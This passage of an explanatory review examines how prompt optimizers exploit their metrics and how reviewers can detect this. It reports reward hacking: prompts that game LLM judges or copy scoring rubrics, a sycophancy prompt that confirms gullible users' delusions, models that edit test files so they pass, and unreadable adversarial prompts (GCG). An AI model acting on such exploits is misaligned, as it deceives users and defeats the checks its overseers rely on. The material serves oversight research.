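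Neither experiment optimized a reusable prompt, but in Wahi's report an optimizer built a judge's bias into one. In the contract suites, an LLM judge compared the agent's explanation of a violation with the reviewer's and gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding violations.

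Under Wahi's broader definition, this is reward hacking even though the agent's work didn't get worse. The mechanism is convincing because the preamble added vocabulary and no new findings, but the 57-point jump is a weak estimate of its effect. The suites scored this way had at most 19 cases each. If both rates come from one suite, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. The two rates would then cover different numbers of explanations, and Wahi doesn't say why. Wahi also doesn't give the precision before and after the change.

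In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) ran GEPA with GPT-6 on a financial analysis task that a program scored by fixed rules. The score on held-out examples rose from 0.704 to 0.844. The new prompt contained a section of style rules that reproduced parts of the scoring rubric, including a template for the summary and a warning that violations would score zero. GEPA derived these rules from feedback on which parts of each answer had lost marks.

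When Yang and Li then deleted the section and reran the test, the score fell to 0.809. They therefore attribute about 0.035 of the gain, or a quarter, to gaming the rubric and the remaining 0.105 to better instructions, such as a clearer order for the calculations.

The figures make the division look clearer than it is. If the company wants summaries in that template, the style rules correctly specify something the original prompt left out. Removing them left the format score perfect but lowered accuracy from 0.687 to 0.617, which suggests that "accuracy" partly measured whether the summary matched a template. Someone who needs correct figures would call that a fault in the metric, but someone who feeds the summaries into another program might not. The measurement also seems to rest on only 20 held-out examples, and removing one section of a prompt can change how a model responds to the others.

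Feedback from an LLM critic can also add a false statement to a prompt. In the logic puzzles used by Melcer and colleagues, for example, the added statement nearly banned the answer "unknown".

### How often this happens

Nobody has measured how often optimized prompts exploit their metrics across ordinary tasks. PrefPO's figures come closest, but they cover one benchmark and two optimizers, and they are based on a broad definition of hacking. Wahi collected failures while working on other goals and warns readers not to infer how common they are from the report.

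In many runs, the optimizer finds nothing to exploit or achieves a gain that looks genuine. When Yang and Li tried GEPA on the same financial task with Qwen3.8-flash, the score rose by only 0.002, which is within the noise. On Wahi's largest suite, optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. The similar gains make memorization unlikely, but an LLM judge scored both sets, so a phrase that the judge scored favorably would have raised both pass rates.

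*P^2O* (2026) argues against the suspicion that GEPA takes shortcuts. The method uses GEPA to find prompts for maths problems that a model usually gets wrong, then trains the model to solve them without those prompts. GEPA used fewer than 300 of the 1,980 hard problems to write prompt edits, and kept a prompt only if the prompt also helped on 300 others. The trained model improved on six separate benchmarks without any special prompt, which a list of memorized answers could not have achieved.

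The argument is convincing for memorized answers, but it doesn't cover tricks that raise a scorer's marks on any input, because those would also have passed the test on the 300 other problems. Few such tricks are possible in maths, where a final answer is either right or wrong and a program can usually check it. A judge that compares explanations of a contract clause has no such answer to check against.

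## Does an optimized prompt say what it makes the model do?

Anyone who read the contract and finance prompts could have found some of their faults, because the preamble of standard terms and the style rules copied from the scoring rubric were in plain English. If reinforcement learning had taught a model the same tricks, they would be in its weights, where nobody can read them. Prompt optimization looks easier to oversee than reinforcement learning because a person can read the prompt and delete the bad parts before they affect customers.

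That advantage depends on prompt faithfulness. A prompt is unfaithful if it causes behaviour it doesn't mention or describes behaviour that never occurs. Unmentioned behaviour is more dangerous, because a reviewer may approve the prompt without knowing what it does.

### Three rewards with a deliberate flaw

Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested the idea directly in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They released a first version in February and an improved one in June. The experiments described below are from the February version.

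The usual way to catch reward hacking in a trained model is to monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Biddulph and Carroll point out several weaknesses in this method. Some models answer without writing any reasoning, and others may reason in ways that people can't follow. A model can also make a simple decision in one step without writing it down. Since the reasoning appears one task at a time, nobody can read the whole strategy in advance or edit it.

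They built three environments whose rewards encourage bad behaviour:

- **Hinted multiple choice.** The questions come from MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and half of them include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint where there is one and answering correctly where there isn't.
- **Targeted sycophancy.** Simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show whether each user follows AI advice uncritically or checks it. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users, so a model gains by working out who is gullible.
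- **Word chains.** The model links words through common phrases, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE (from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice"), and then criticizes its own chain. An LLM grader reads the criticism, so a model that admits a weak link may lose marks for it.

In each environment, the researchers trained models by reinforcement learning and separately used GEPA to optimize a system prompt. They then compared the two methods at similar rates of hacking, checking whether the GEPA prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models mentioned it in their chain of thought.

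In all three environments, a large majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hacking, while the trained models mentioned it less consistently. The difference was clearest for sycophancy. One GEPA prompt instructed the model to search the user's history for signs of trust or scepticism, dismiss sceptical users' ideas as delusions, and confirm trusting users' ideas as fact. The trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't share the user's belief, but they very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to trust.

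The choice of environments favours prompts in this comparison. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose ones where a model can hack without reasoning about it, and they expected chain-of-thought monitoring to do badly there. They note that hacking in coding tasks usually requires planning, which makes it easier to find in the reasoning. The result also concerns prompts that caused frequent hacking. A reader might find much less to notice in a prompt that leads the model to mislead one customer in 200.

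*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) offers some independent support from a different kind of experiment. It prints the prompts that GEPA wrote for teams of agents that could obtain information through a designated query. For two Qwen models, the prompts contained rules for predicting the answer from visible features of the task, so the agents could succeed without relying on the query. This strategy, which wasn't necessarily reward hacking, is visible in the prompts but would not have been clear from the team's success rate alone.

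### Deleting the exploit

If a prompt describes its exploit, someone can delete the description and keep the rest. Biddulph and Carroll call this prompt sanitization. They had a language model do the editing, but a person could do it too, because each optimization run produces only one prompt.

They also developed an automatic way to shorten a prompt by removing the parts that don't contribute to the reward. The sycophancy prompt, for instance, included a page of advice on bold type, headings and tone. Shortening should help a reviewer because a successful exploit contributes to the reward and so should remain in the prompt. The table paraphrases the shortened prompt before and after sanitization.

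| Part of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User's history | Look for signs of trust or scepticism | Deleted |
| Sceptical users | Deny the claim and cite psychology, stress and neuroscience | Kept, now for every user |
| Trusting users | Confirm the claim and cite surveillance, hidden technology and quantum mechanics | Deleted |
| Practical advice | Sound professional and match the chosen version of reality | Sound professional |

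The researchers generally found that sanitization lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and reduced the hacking rate. A simple calculation shows why the two rewards move in opposite directions. Suppose a model can answer 80% of exam questions correctly, and 50 out of 100 questions carry a misleading hint. These are invented numbers:

- With a prompt to follow every hint, the model gets the proxy reward on all 50 hinted questions and 40 of the others, for a total of 90. Only 40 of its answers are correct.
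- Without that instruction, it answers 80 questions correctly, but the proxy rewards only the 40 that had no hint, plus any wrong answers that happen to match a hint.

The model is now twice as accurate, but its score has fallen by more than half. Biddulph and Carroll could tell that this kind of change was an improvement because they had built a true reward to check it against. An ordinary team has only the lower score, which could also mean that the deleted text was useful, as some of the style rules in Yang and Li's financial prompt may have been. A team that sanitizes a prompt therefore needs people to grade some outputs from both versions.

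*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a parallel in models whose weights were changed by reinforcement learning. The model has to write an arithmetic expression in one file but can cheat by altering another file that contains the test. During training, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt: "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." Two Qwen models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, learned to cheat nearly every time. When the researchers removed the sentence after training, the cheating almost disappeared.

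This suggests that deleting text can stop even a heavily reinforced exploit. But the sentence doesn't mention altering the test, and a reviewer who knew nothing about the training would have little reason to delete it. The same words can affect two models differently, so a reviewer has to know which model will receive the prompt and, ideally, how its developers trained it.

### Exploits that stay out of the text

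An optimizer adds instructions that change the score, so it may not write down an exploit that the task model already uses under the starting prompt. Biddulph and Carroll found this in an early version of the word-chain environment. The user's request asked the model to assess each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but even before optimization the model often wrote no criticism. This already avoided the penalty, so the optimized prompt didn't necessarily tell the model to leave criticism out. The researchers had to change the request to "for each phrase, list as many reasons as possible that it might be invalid".

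The refund team could run into this if it added a courtesy judge that gave higher scores for flattery. A task model that already flattered customers would score well from the beginning, and the final prompt might not mention compliments. A manager who read the whole prompt could correctly conclude that the optimizer had not added flattery, but the model would still flatter customers.

Sanitization can also leave behind phrases that cause hacking indirectly. Biddulph and Carroll describe three cases in which the editing model removed the main description of the exploit but the hacking did not stop completely:

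- The prompt still contained sample outputs that demonstrated the exploit.
- In the multiple-choice environment, some hints took the form of a fake computer script that seemed to grade the answers. A prompt that began "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy answers from the script more often.
- In the sycophancy environment, an instruction to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

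The hacking rate still fell in these cases, and the researchers think a careful person could spot such phrases. That seems right for the list of jargon, which would look odd in advice for people with delusions. The "logic engine" line is harder to spot because it looks like the harmless role-play that people often put at the top of prompts. Its effect depends on what some of the questions contain, so a reviewer who read the prompt without the questions would probably leave it in.

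The third limitation is that in two of the three environments, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to express in words. They partly closed the gap by showing GEPA sample outputs from a "teacher", a model already trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. This helped even when GEPA didn't receive the teacher's reasoning.

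The gap matters to anyone who wants to use prompt optimization to find out what reinforcement learning would teach a model, because a readable GEPA prompt may describe only the part of the strategy that can be put into words. One reader of the study suggested comparing the internal activity of the trained model with that of the prompted one, which might show some of what the prompt leaves out. Another suggestion was to repeat the optimization with different random seeds and check whether the resulting prompts are similar, since a single run could easily miss a trick that appears in only one run out of five.

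### Prompts that nobody could read

GEPA's prompts in this study were always at least partly understandable, but other kinds of search produce prompts that are not. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) trace this finding to 2019, when researchers discovered short, meaningless strings that reliably pushed a model towards a chosen output. In 2021, other researchers optimized "soft prompts", lists of numbers that go into the model in place of words. These worked better than natural prompts, but became gibberish when the researchers converted them to the nearest words.

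The best-known method for finding such strings is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from 2023. It starts with a string of tokens and repeats these steps:

1. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens, at each position, would most increase the probability of the desired answer.
2. It creates a batch of new strings, each with one randomly chosen position changed to one of the promising tokens.
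3. It runs the model on every string in the batch and keeps the best.

Nothing in this procedure requires the string to mean anything. If a is the desired answer and p the prompt, basic GCG minimizes

$$-\ln P(a \mid p)$$

which is low whenever the prompt makes the answer likely. Nando Tezoh and colleagues argue that this leaves the problem badly defined, since a vast number of strings can make an answer likely and very few of them are sentences. They add a term for how probable the prompt itself is as ordinary text:

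$$-\ln P(a \mid p) - \ln P(p)$$

Suppose the answer is "Shakespeare". The model might give it a probability of 0.80 after a natural question and 0.95 after a garbled string. The negative log-probability of the prompt text itself might be 20 nats for the question and 90 nats for the string. Lower scores are better, so the garbled string ranks first under the first formula (0.05 against 0.22), but the question ranks first under the second (20.2 against 90.1). The term added in the second formula is the prior from Bayes' rule, the same term that separated instructions that fitted the examples equally well.

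The researchers tested this on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. For each of 371 question-answer pairs, they searched for ten-token prompts that would produce the answer. Many of the strings that GCG found were close to unreadable, but they made the model far more confident in the answer than the original human question did. Adding the new term to GCG lowered the model's confidence to about the level produced by the human questions, but the prompts were still noticeably less natural than those questions.

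Their own method produced the most natural prompts of all the methods, though these gave slightly less confidence in the answer than the human questions did. It starts with a plausible question, written by a model trained to work backwards from answers, and then proposes small edits that replace, insert or delete tokens. It accepts or rejects each edit at random, with odds that depend on how the edit changes the value of the combined formula.

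The experiment shows that unreadable prompts still worked on at least one small model in 2026. It doesn't show how the largest current models respond to them, and it concerns prompts for single answers rather than reusable instructions. Teams that use a hosted model usually can't run GCG, because it needs the model's gradients.

Token-level search can produce meaningful prompts on ordinary tasks too. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026), which also treats the search as sampling from a probability distribution over prompts, reports finding them on simple diagnostic tasks with Qwen2.5 models. Applying the method to instructions from APE raised average accuracy on the 24 induction tasks from 60.04% to 63.23%. The paper warns that the method can overfit small sets of examples and takes a lot of computation.

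### Readable but misleading

A prompt can be good English and still not describe what it makes the model do. An example comes from research on "evil twins", which are machine-made prompts that produce the same behaviour as a natural prompt. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report that pushing these prompts towards fluent language produced text that read well but bore little resemblance to the original question. This may be worse for oversight than gibberish, because a reviewer can see that a string of random tokens explains nothing.

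Language models can write prompts like this too. The instruction that APE selected for a rhyming task in 2022 was a clear sentence about capital letters. More recently, Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's metric and found a prompt with added trivia. A reviewer might have thought the trivia pointless, but few would have predicted how much it would lower GPT-5 mini's accuracy.

It is generally hard to tell from a prompt's text how large its effect will be. Similar instructions in OPRO produced very different results, although the models in those experiments are now old and short phrases mattered a lot for the task. GEPA's prompts typically contain detailed rules instead, and a rule such as "cite clause 5.1 for faulty goods" is much easier to connect to what the model does.

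### Why optimizers write in plain English

APE, OPRO and GEPA don't include P(p) in their scores. Their prompts are readable because a language model writes them. That model acts as the prior, and the methods use the metric only to choose among candidates that already look like instructions. Biddulph and Carroll therefore don't expect methods like GEPA to produce illegible prompts unless someone trains the writing model to write them.

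Developers have begun to train models to write prompts, aiming to improve performance rather than to make the prompts illegible. *RLPE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write prompts that improve the results of a separate task model. It also describes two systems from 2025: PRL, which learns to write a prompt from a description of the task, and Prompt-MII, which learns to write one from labelled examples.

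This could gradually weaken the prior. If the reward depends only on the task model's score, a strange phrase that adds half a point earns more reward than a clear one that adds nothing. Many rounds of training might then favour wording that raises the score for reasons readers can't see. This is a prediction, since none of these studies measured whether such training makes prompts less faithful. Biddulph and Carroll suggest training the writing model by reinforcement learning to close the performance gap, but that could undermine the readability they value. A penalty for unnatural text would help keep the prompts fluent, but the evil twins show that fluent prompts aren't always faithful.

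### What a reviewer can conclude

An explicit exploit in a prompt is evidence that the metric rewards the exploit, or at least does not penalize it, and the team can then repair the metric. In the multiple-choice environment, a prompt about following hints shows that the team should remove the hints from the data. In the word-chain environment, a prompt that discourages self-criticism shows that the grader shouldn't read the commentary. A prompt can also reveal details of the reward that nobody thought to look for. For example, the sycophancy prompts often recommended mental health professionals to sceptical users because the reward included a criterion for suggesting a human to talk to.

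A suspicious line in an optimized prompt may have no effect. The optimizer may have added it after one bad batch and kept it because a different edit in the same rewrite raised the score. Deleting the line and rerunning the prompt is a better test than reading it, but if two lines have the same effect, deleting either one alone would change little.

Finding no exploit in a prompt is weaker evidence than finding one. In a hypothetical set of 100 optimized prompts, 20 exploit their metric. A reviewer who spots 16 of them and raises no false alarms approves 84 prompts, of which four, or about 5%, still contain an exploit. If the reviewer spots only half of the exploits, the share is about 11%. Reading the prompts is worthwhile in both cases, but these rates leave out exploits that the task model already had before optimization, which reading can't reveal.

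The text of an optimized prompt also doesn't show what the optimizer removed. In Wahi's contract system, the damage came from deleting the rules on tax compliance, and a reviewer who saw only the new prompt would have found nothing wrong with any sentence in it. Comparing it with the old prompt would reveal the deletion, but the reviewer would still have to know that the rules mattered. Reviewers also need outside knowledge to spot false statements, such as the logic-puzzle prompt's claim that every puzzle had a definite answer.

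Reading the prompt also becomes less reliable if the optimizer learns from the reviewer's decisions. For example, a manager might reject a refund prompt because it tells the model to give only a clause number, and the next version might tell it to use "maximum concision, with the reference first". If that wording has the same effect and the manager approves it, the prompt has passed both the script and the manager's review, but customers still get only a clause number.

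## Can a metric be made to carry what the user wants?

Reading an optimized prompt can reveal that the metric rewards the wrong thing, but only after the search has used the metric. The refund team could try to improve the metric first by writing a better scoring script, using an LLM judge, or learning a metric from staff opinions.

### What each kind of metric records

Suppose a customer asks on day 12 to return unwanted shoes, and an experienced member of staff has written a good reply for comparison.

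| Metric | How it applies here | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Compares the chosen clause with the label | Whether the decision agrees with the label | The reply itself |
| Overlap score | Counts the words shared with the staff reply | Similar wording | Whether one changed word reverses the meaning |
| Programmatic check | Looks for the clause number and counts the words | Anything that code can define exactly | Whether the clause fits the case, and courtesy |
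| LLM judge with a rubric | Rates correctness and courtesy from 1 to 5 | Qualities that code can't define | Anything missing from the rubric, and facts the judge can't look up |
| Pairwise preference | Asks someone which of two replies is better | An overall verdict, including reasons the person couldn't put into words | Why, by how much, and whether either reply is acceptable |

Overlap scores are the easiest metrics to fool. If the staff reply is "You can return the shoes for a full refund", "You cannot return the shoes for a full refund" scores 0.8 because the two sentences share eight of their ten different words, while "Yes, send them back and we'll repay everything" scores 0 because it shares no words with the reply.

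Code can be much more precise when the team has the facts on record. For example, a script can compare the amount in the reply with the amount the customer paid. But it can't easily tell whether the reply answers the customer's other question.

An LLM judge can carry what the user wants, but it may misjudge how serious a fault is. In Wahi's code-quality suite, a judge scored a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the service never released its memory and would crash under sustained load. A human expert scored it 1. The judge also praised a library's error handling as defensive when the code silently discarded every error. In a contract suite, an agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. A judge of refund replies might similarly give a high score to a well-written email that states the wrong amount.

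A person choosing between two replies can consider things that aren't in a rubric. But if both replies promise a refund that the company can't give, the person still has to pick one.

### People revise their criteria while grading

All these metrics need someone to decide what counts as good. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied how people make that decision. They built a tool called EvalGen, which works as follows:

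1. A language model reads the user's prompt and suggests criteria in plain language, which the user can edit.
2. A model writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as a prompt for an LLM judge.
3. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with the user's marks.

The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses its criteria without human help. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Each set wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On 84 summaries of medical calls, each set caught only 33% of the bad outputs, so an optimizer using either set would have given full marks to about two-thirds of the bad summaries.

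Shankar and colleagues then asked nine people who build products with language models to use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The model's task was to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift.

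Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, began by failing any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun, and later wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. Another participant said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" after having to reconsider the rule against hashtags because some outputs named "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike".

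Some of this drift brings the criteria closer to the user's intent, as when someone finds an error they hadn't thought of and realizes it matters. Relaxing "all" to "most" is harder to interpret. The stricter rule may have been unreasonable, or the participants may have got used to the model's mistakes, and the study can't show which.

The study was also small, and most of the experts were working on a task that wasn't their own. With more time, their criteria might have settled. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria changed in response to the outputs, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare the process to the way teachers update a marking scheme as they find common errors.

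Prompt optimization makes the problem worse because each new prompt can produce kinds of output that nobody has graded, such as the six-word refund reply. General criteria offer some protection. A bare clause number would fail a rule that the reply must settle the customer's request, even if nobody had foreseen such a reply. But a person or an LLM judge has to apply a rule that general, and the judge may apply it badly.

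### What models supply without being asked

An incomplete metric does less harm if the task model meets the missing requirements anyway. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, models met about two fifths of the missing requirements. They met 70.7% of those about format, such as opening with a summary, probably because developers train models to follow such conventions in all tasks. The reasoning model o3-mini did somewhat better than average, meeting 44.7% of the missing requirements overall.

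These guesses varied widely from prompt to prompt even when Yang and colleagues controlled for conflicts between requirements. The standard deviation across prompts was 7.9 points for an unstated requirement and 0.8 for a stated one. Model updates also lowered performance. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to make its output easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. Across several updates, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

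A metric that checks each requirement can detect such losses even if the prompt doesn't mention the requirement. It also gives an optimizer more information than a general judge does, as the three writing tasks showed. On a fourth task, building websites from a prompt that developers had shared online, separate checks raised accuracy from 0.441 to 0.535, which still left almost half of the requirements unmet.

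The list of requirements was also partly a matter of opinion. A language model generated candidates from existing prompts, likely failures and actual errors, and the researchers kept any that at least one of three annotators considered important. The refund team would have to settle its own disagreements about what is important. If one manager wants every reply to offer store credit and another finds the offer pushy, the optimizer will optimize for whichever preference is in the metric.

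### Calibrating a judge

If a judge's scores differ from people's, the obvious remedy is to rewrite its instructions. Wahi tried this over six rounds with the judge that rated code quality in 54 repositories. Exact agreement is the share of repositories where the judge's score matched the reference score. Average error is the mean distance between the two scores on the five-point scale.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
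|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 46.3% (25 of 54) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | A cap on the score for memory leaks | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | A cap on the score for subscriptions left open | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to what the instructions said did not improve agreement. In the sixth round, Wahi left the rubric alone and changed only the order of the output. A language model writes in sequence, so the score can depend on the rationale if the rationale comes first, whereas a judge that gives the score first can then produce reasons to justify it.

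Agreement rose by five repositories from the fifth round but by only three from the original rubric, and each figure comes from a single run. The caps in rounds 3 and 5 targeted specific defects that may have affected too few repositories to change the total much. The results don't show that better rubrics are useless in general.

The reference scores are another weakness. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model scored the other 39, after Wahi had tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. Higher agreement with the reference scores could therefore mean that the judge had come to resemble that model rather than an engineer.

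Calibration can also overfit. Wahi reports 80% agreement with human labels on the 15 repositories used for tuning, but 51.9% with the same prompt on all 54. If those 15 were the ones the engineers scored, the judge agreed with the labels on 12 of them and on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The gap could come from memorizing the tuning set or from differences between the engineers' labels and the model's.

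### Learning a metric from ratings

Instead of writing a rubric and hoping that it matches people's judgements, a team can start from the judgements. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, describe a method that needs about 80 rated outputs:

1. A language model proposes criteria for the task and turns them into LLM judges, 17 by default.
2. The method adds existing metrics from a library of 48 and selects the 30 candidates that seem most relevant.
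3. A regression finds how to weight the candidates so that their combined score best predicts the human ratings.
4. The method keeps the five candidates with the largest weights, fits the regression again, and removes any generated judge whose score goes down as the ratings go up.

The refund team's staff could rate 80 replies without explaining their ratings, and the method might show that they care most about whether a reply gives a date for the refund. The team could then inspect the criteria and their weights, which is easier than interpreting a reward model's parameters.

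Ryan and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two sets of scores order the same outputs. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and random scores would give a τ of 0 on average. With Qwen3 32B as the judge, the learned metrics had τ values between 0.145 and 0.382 on five tasks and beat an ordinary LLM judge on all of them. The highest value was for product descriptions, where the ordinary judge reached 0.272. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the learned metric for travel plans was no better than random (−0.034).

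These figures are low, since without ties a τ of 0.35 means the metric orders about two pairs in three as people do. On three of the tasks, the learned metrics scored deliberately worsened outputs lower in 81% to 98% of cases. But a language model devised how to worsen the outputs, and the damage was probably easier to spot than the differences between ordinary outputs.

A weak metric may still be good enough for some optimization. Ryan and colleagues ran GEPA on an agent that handles simulated airline customers. Its success rate on 25 test tasks was 60% before optimization, 68% after optimizing against the true measure of success, and 72% after optimizing against a learned metric. The difference between 68% and 72% is one task, so the two metrics did about equally well. The learned metric may have helped because its judges produce explanations along with their scores, which give GEPA more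 information than a pass or a fail.

But the learned metric came from 200 runs labelled with the true measure of success, not from human ratings. The experiment shows that a metric learned from reliable labels can guide an optimizer, but not whether one learned from 80 staff opinions could. Ryan and colleagues warn that a metric learned from few examples can pick up accidental features of the data, and they recommend that experts review it. If the best-rated refund replies all happened to be about shoes, the regression might give weight to a judge that gives higher scores to short, simple cases.

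### Asking which output is better

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, do without a written metric. Like PrefPO, their method compares outputs instead of scoring them, but they designed it for a person to make the comparisons. A language model first writes a pool of candidate prompts from a few examples or a first draft. The search then repeats these steps:

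1. A small neural network predicts how good each prompt is, based on the user's choices so far.
2. The method selects the prompt with the highest prediction and a rival that looks promising but differs from those already tried.
3. The user sees one response from each prompt and picks the better one.
4. The network trains again with the new choice included.

The method assumes that each prompt p has a hidden value u(p) for the user, and that the user prefers p₁ to p₂ with probability

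$$P(p_1 \succ p_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(p_1) - u(p_2))}}$$

If the values of two prompts differ by 1, the user picks the better prompt 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, the user picks it 88% of the time. The network therefore has to learn from choices that are sometimes wrong.

In one test, the task was to name the larger of two animals. The best instruction at the start was to choose the second animal, which was right 30% of the time. After 60 rounds, the best instruction was to choose the animal that isn't a fish (55%), and after 120 it was to choose the larger animal (100%). A refund team that made 120 such choices, each between two replies, would have to read 240 replies.

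Lin and colleagues simulated the user's choices in these experiments, using each prompt's accuracy on a whole validation set as its hidden value. A real user would see only one reply from each prompt, and a good prompt can produce a bad reply to a particular email. Real choices would therefore probably be noisier. When the researchers added enough noise, their method lost its advantage over the alternatives. The simulated user also had fixed preferences, so criteria drift could not occur.

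Singhal and colleagues mention a 2025 successor called PDO, which replaces the user's choices with a language model's. People no longer have to do the reading, but the search depends on an LLM judge again.

### Is agreement with raters the right target?

Calibrated judges and learned metrics aim to reproduce people's ratings, but the ratings may not track the result that people want. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tested this in primary school maths teaching. They gave 16 language models transcripts of American lessons for fourth and fifth grade and asked them to rate seven aspects of the teaching. They compared the ratings with two references:

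- scores from trained experts, who had watched videos of the lessons
- value-added measures, which estimate how much a teacher's pupils learned over the year beyond what their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Models that agreed more with the experts did not match the learning gains correspondingly better, and many matched them worse. Combining models often worsened the match further, even when the researchers counted only cases where all three models in a group agreed. Models that spend longer reasoning did no better.

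Hardy and Kim also estimated that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only about 15% of the mismatch with learning. This suggests that rewriting a judge's prompt may do little to fix it, although the study compared a handful of prompting techniques and did not search for the best prompt.

The study covers only one subject and age group, and its evidence has other limits. A value-added measure is a noisy estimate for a whole year, while a transcript covers part of one lesson, so even a perfect rater's scores would match the measure poorly. And because the models rate lessons so similarly, a chance pattern in this sample would appear in most of their ratings. Still, the study shows that agreement with experts can't simply substitute for the result the experts care about.

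The refund team might want customers to get the right refund without having to write again. Staff who rate replies for clarity and courtesy can only guess whether a reply will achieve this. The team could count second emails instead, but a reply that discourages customers from pursuing a valid claim would also lower that count. Outcomes also take days or weeks to arrive, which is too slow for a search that tests dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

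### Does writing a metric make users say what they want?

A defender of metrics could reply that vague prompts have the same gaps, which are just harder to notice. A team can tell a model to be "polite and helpful" without deciding what "helpful" means, but it has to decide in order to define a score. On this view, even a flawed metric is an improvement because it makes the team's assumptions explicit and open to correction.

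The EvalGen study offers some evidence that spelling out requirements is worth the effort. Eight of the nine participants were pleased to find that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, and one said the suggestions helped with writer's block. While grading, another found rules that were missing from the prompt. The gains Yang and colleagues obtained from separate checks also suggest that the effort is worthwhile.

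But the participant who discovered missing rules found them by reading outputs, not by writing a metric. Another participant, who had accepted suggested criteria before grading anything, later said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. A team can write a metric without reading any replies, as the refund team could have done with its script.

A metric can also look exact but leave the important decision open. Two participants in the study had a rule against entities with hashtags. One didn't want the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, and the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which only checked for the "#" character. The code matched one participant's grades but not the other's, and the written criterion didn't show that they disagreed.

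The reply is strongest on priorities. One participant pointed out that some criteria can occasionally fail while others "must absolutely pass". A prompt can only tell the model that a criterion is important, but a metric can express its priority exactly, for instance by giving 0 to any refund reply that makes an impossible promise, however good the rest is.

A team that doesn't think about priorities will probably average its checks, which gives them all equal weight. Suppose the refund metric averages 20 checks, and a new prompt raises the pass rate by one point on 19 of them but lowers it by 15 points on the check for impossible promises. The average rises by 0.2 points, so the optimizer keeps the prompt, although nobody on the team decided that small improvements elsewhere were worth more impossible promises.

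## What keeps an optimizer on the task?

After choosing a metric, the refund team can still limit how the prompt changes, reject some edits automatically, and collect evidence of quality that the optimizer never receives. No controlled study seems to have added such safeguards to a single optimizer one at a time and measured what each prevents. The closest work from 2026 varies a few components of a single system and measures the effect on its score.

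### An acceptance rule and thirteen rejections

The most detailed record comes from the production loop that Wahi ran on contracts and code. Write S for the current prompt, p for a proposed edit and S ⊕ p for the edited prompt. M(p) is 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check, T(p) is 1 if an LLM reviewer approves its text, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The loop applies an edit only if

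$$M(p) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad T(p) = 1$$

and keeps it after rerunning the evaluation only if

$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

The LLM reviewer can't overrule a failed mechanical check. In about fifty iterations over ten suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
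| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed an impossible test case | 1 |

All six edits in the first row had passed the mechanical checks and the LLM reviewer. Only running the prompt revealed that one of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Some of the other counts are weaker evidence. Both rejections for too many examples happened because the loop's instructions allowed the optimizer three examples per round, while its check allowed only one. By one of Wahi's two accounts, the placeholder got past the automatic checks. The list also doesn't show how many bad edits got through, and there was no run without the safeguards for comparison.

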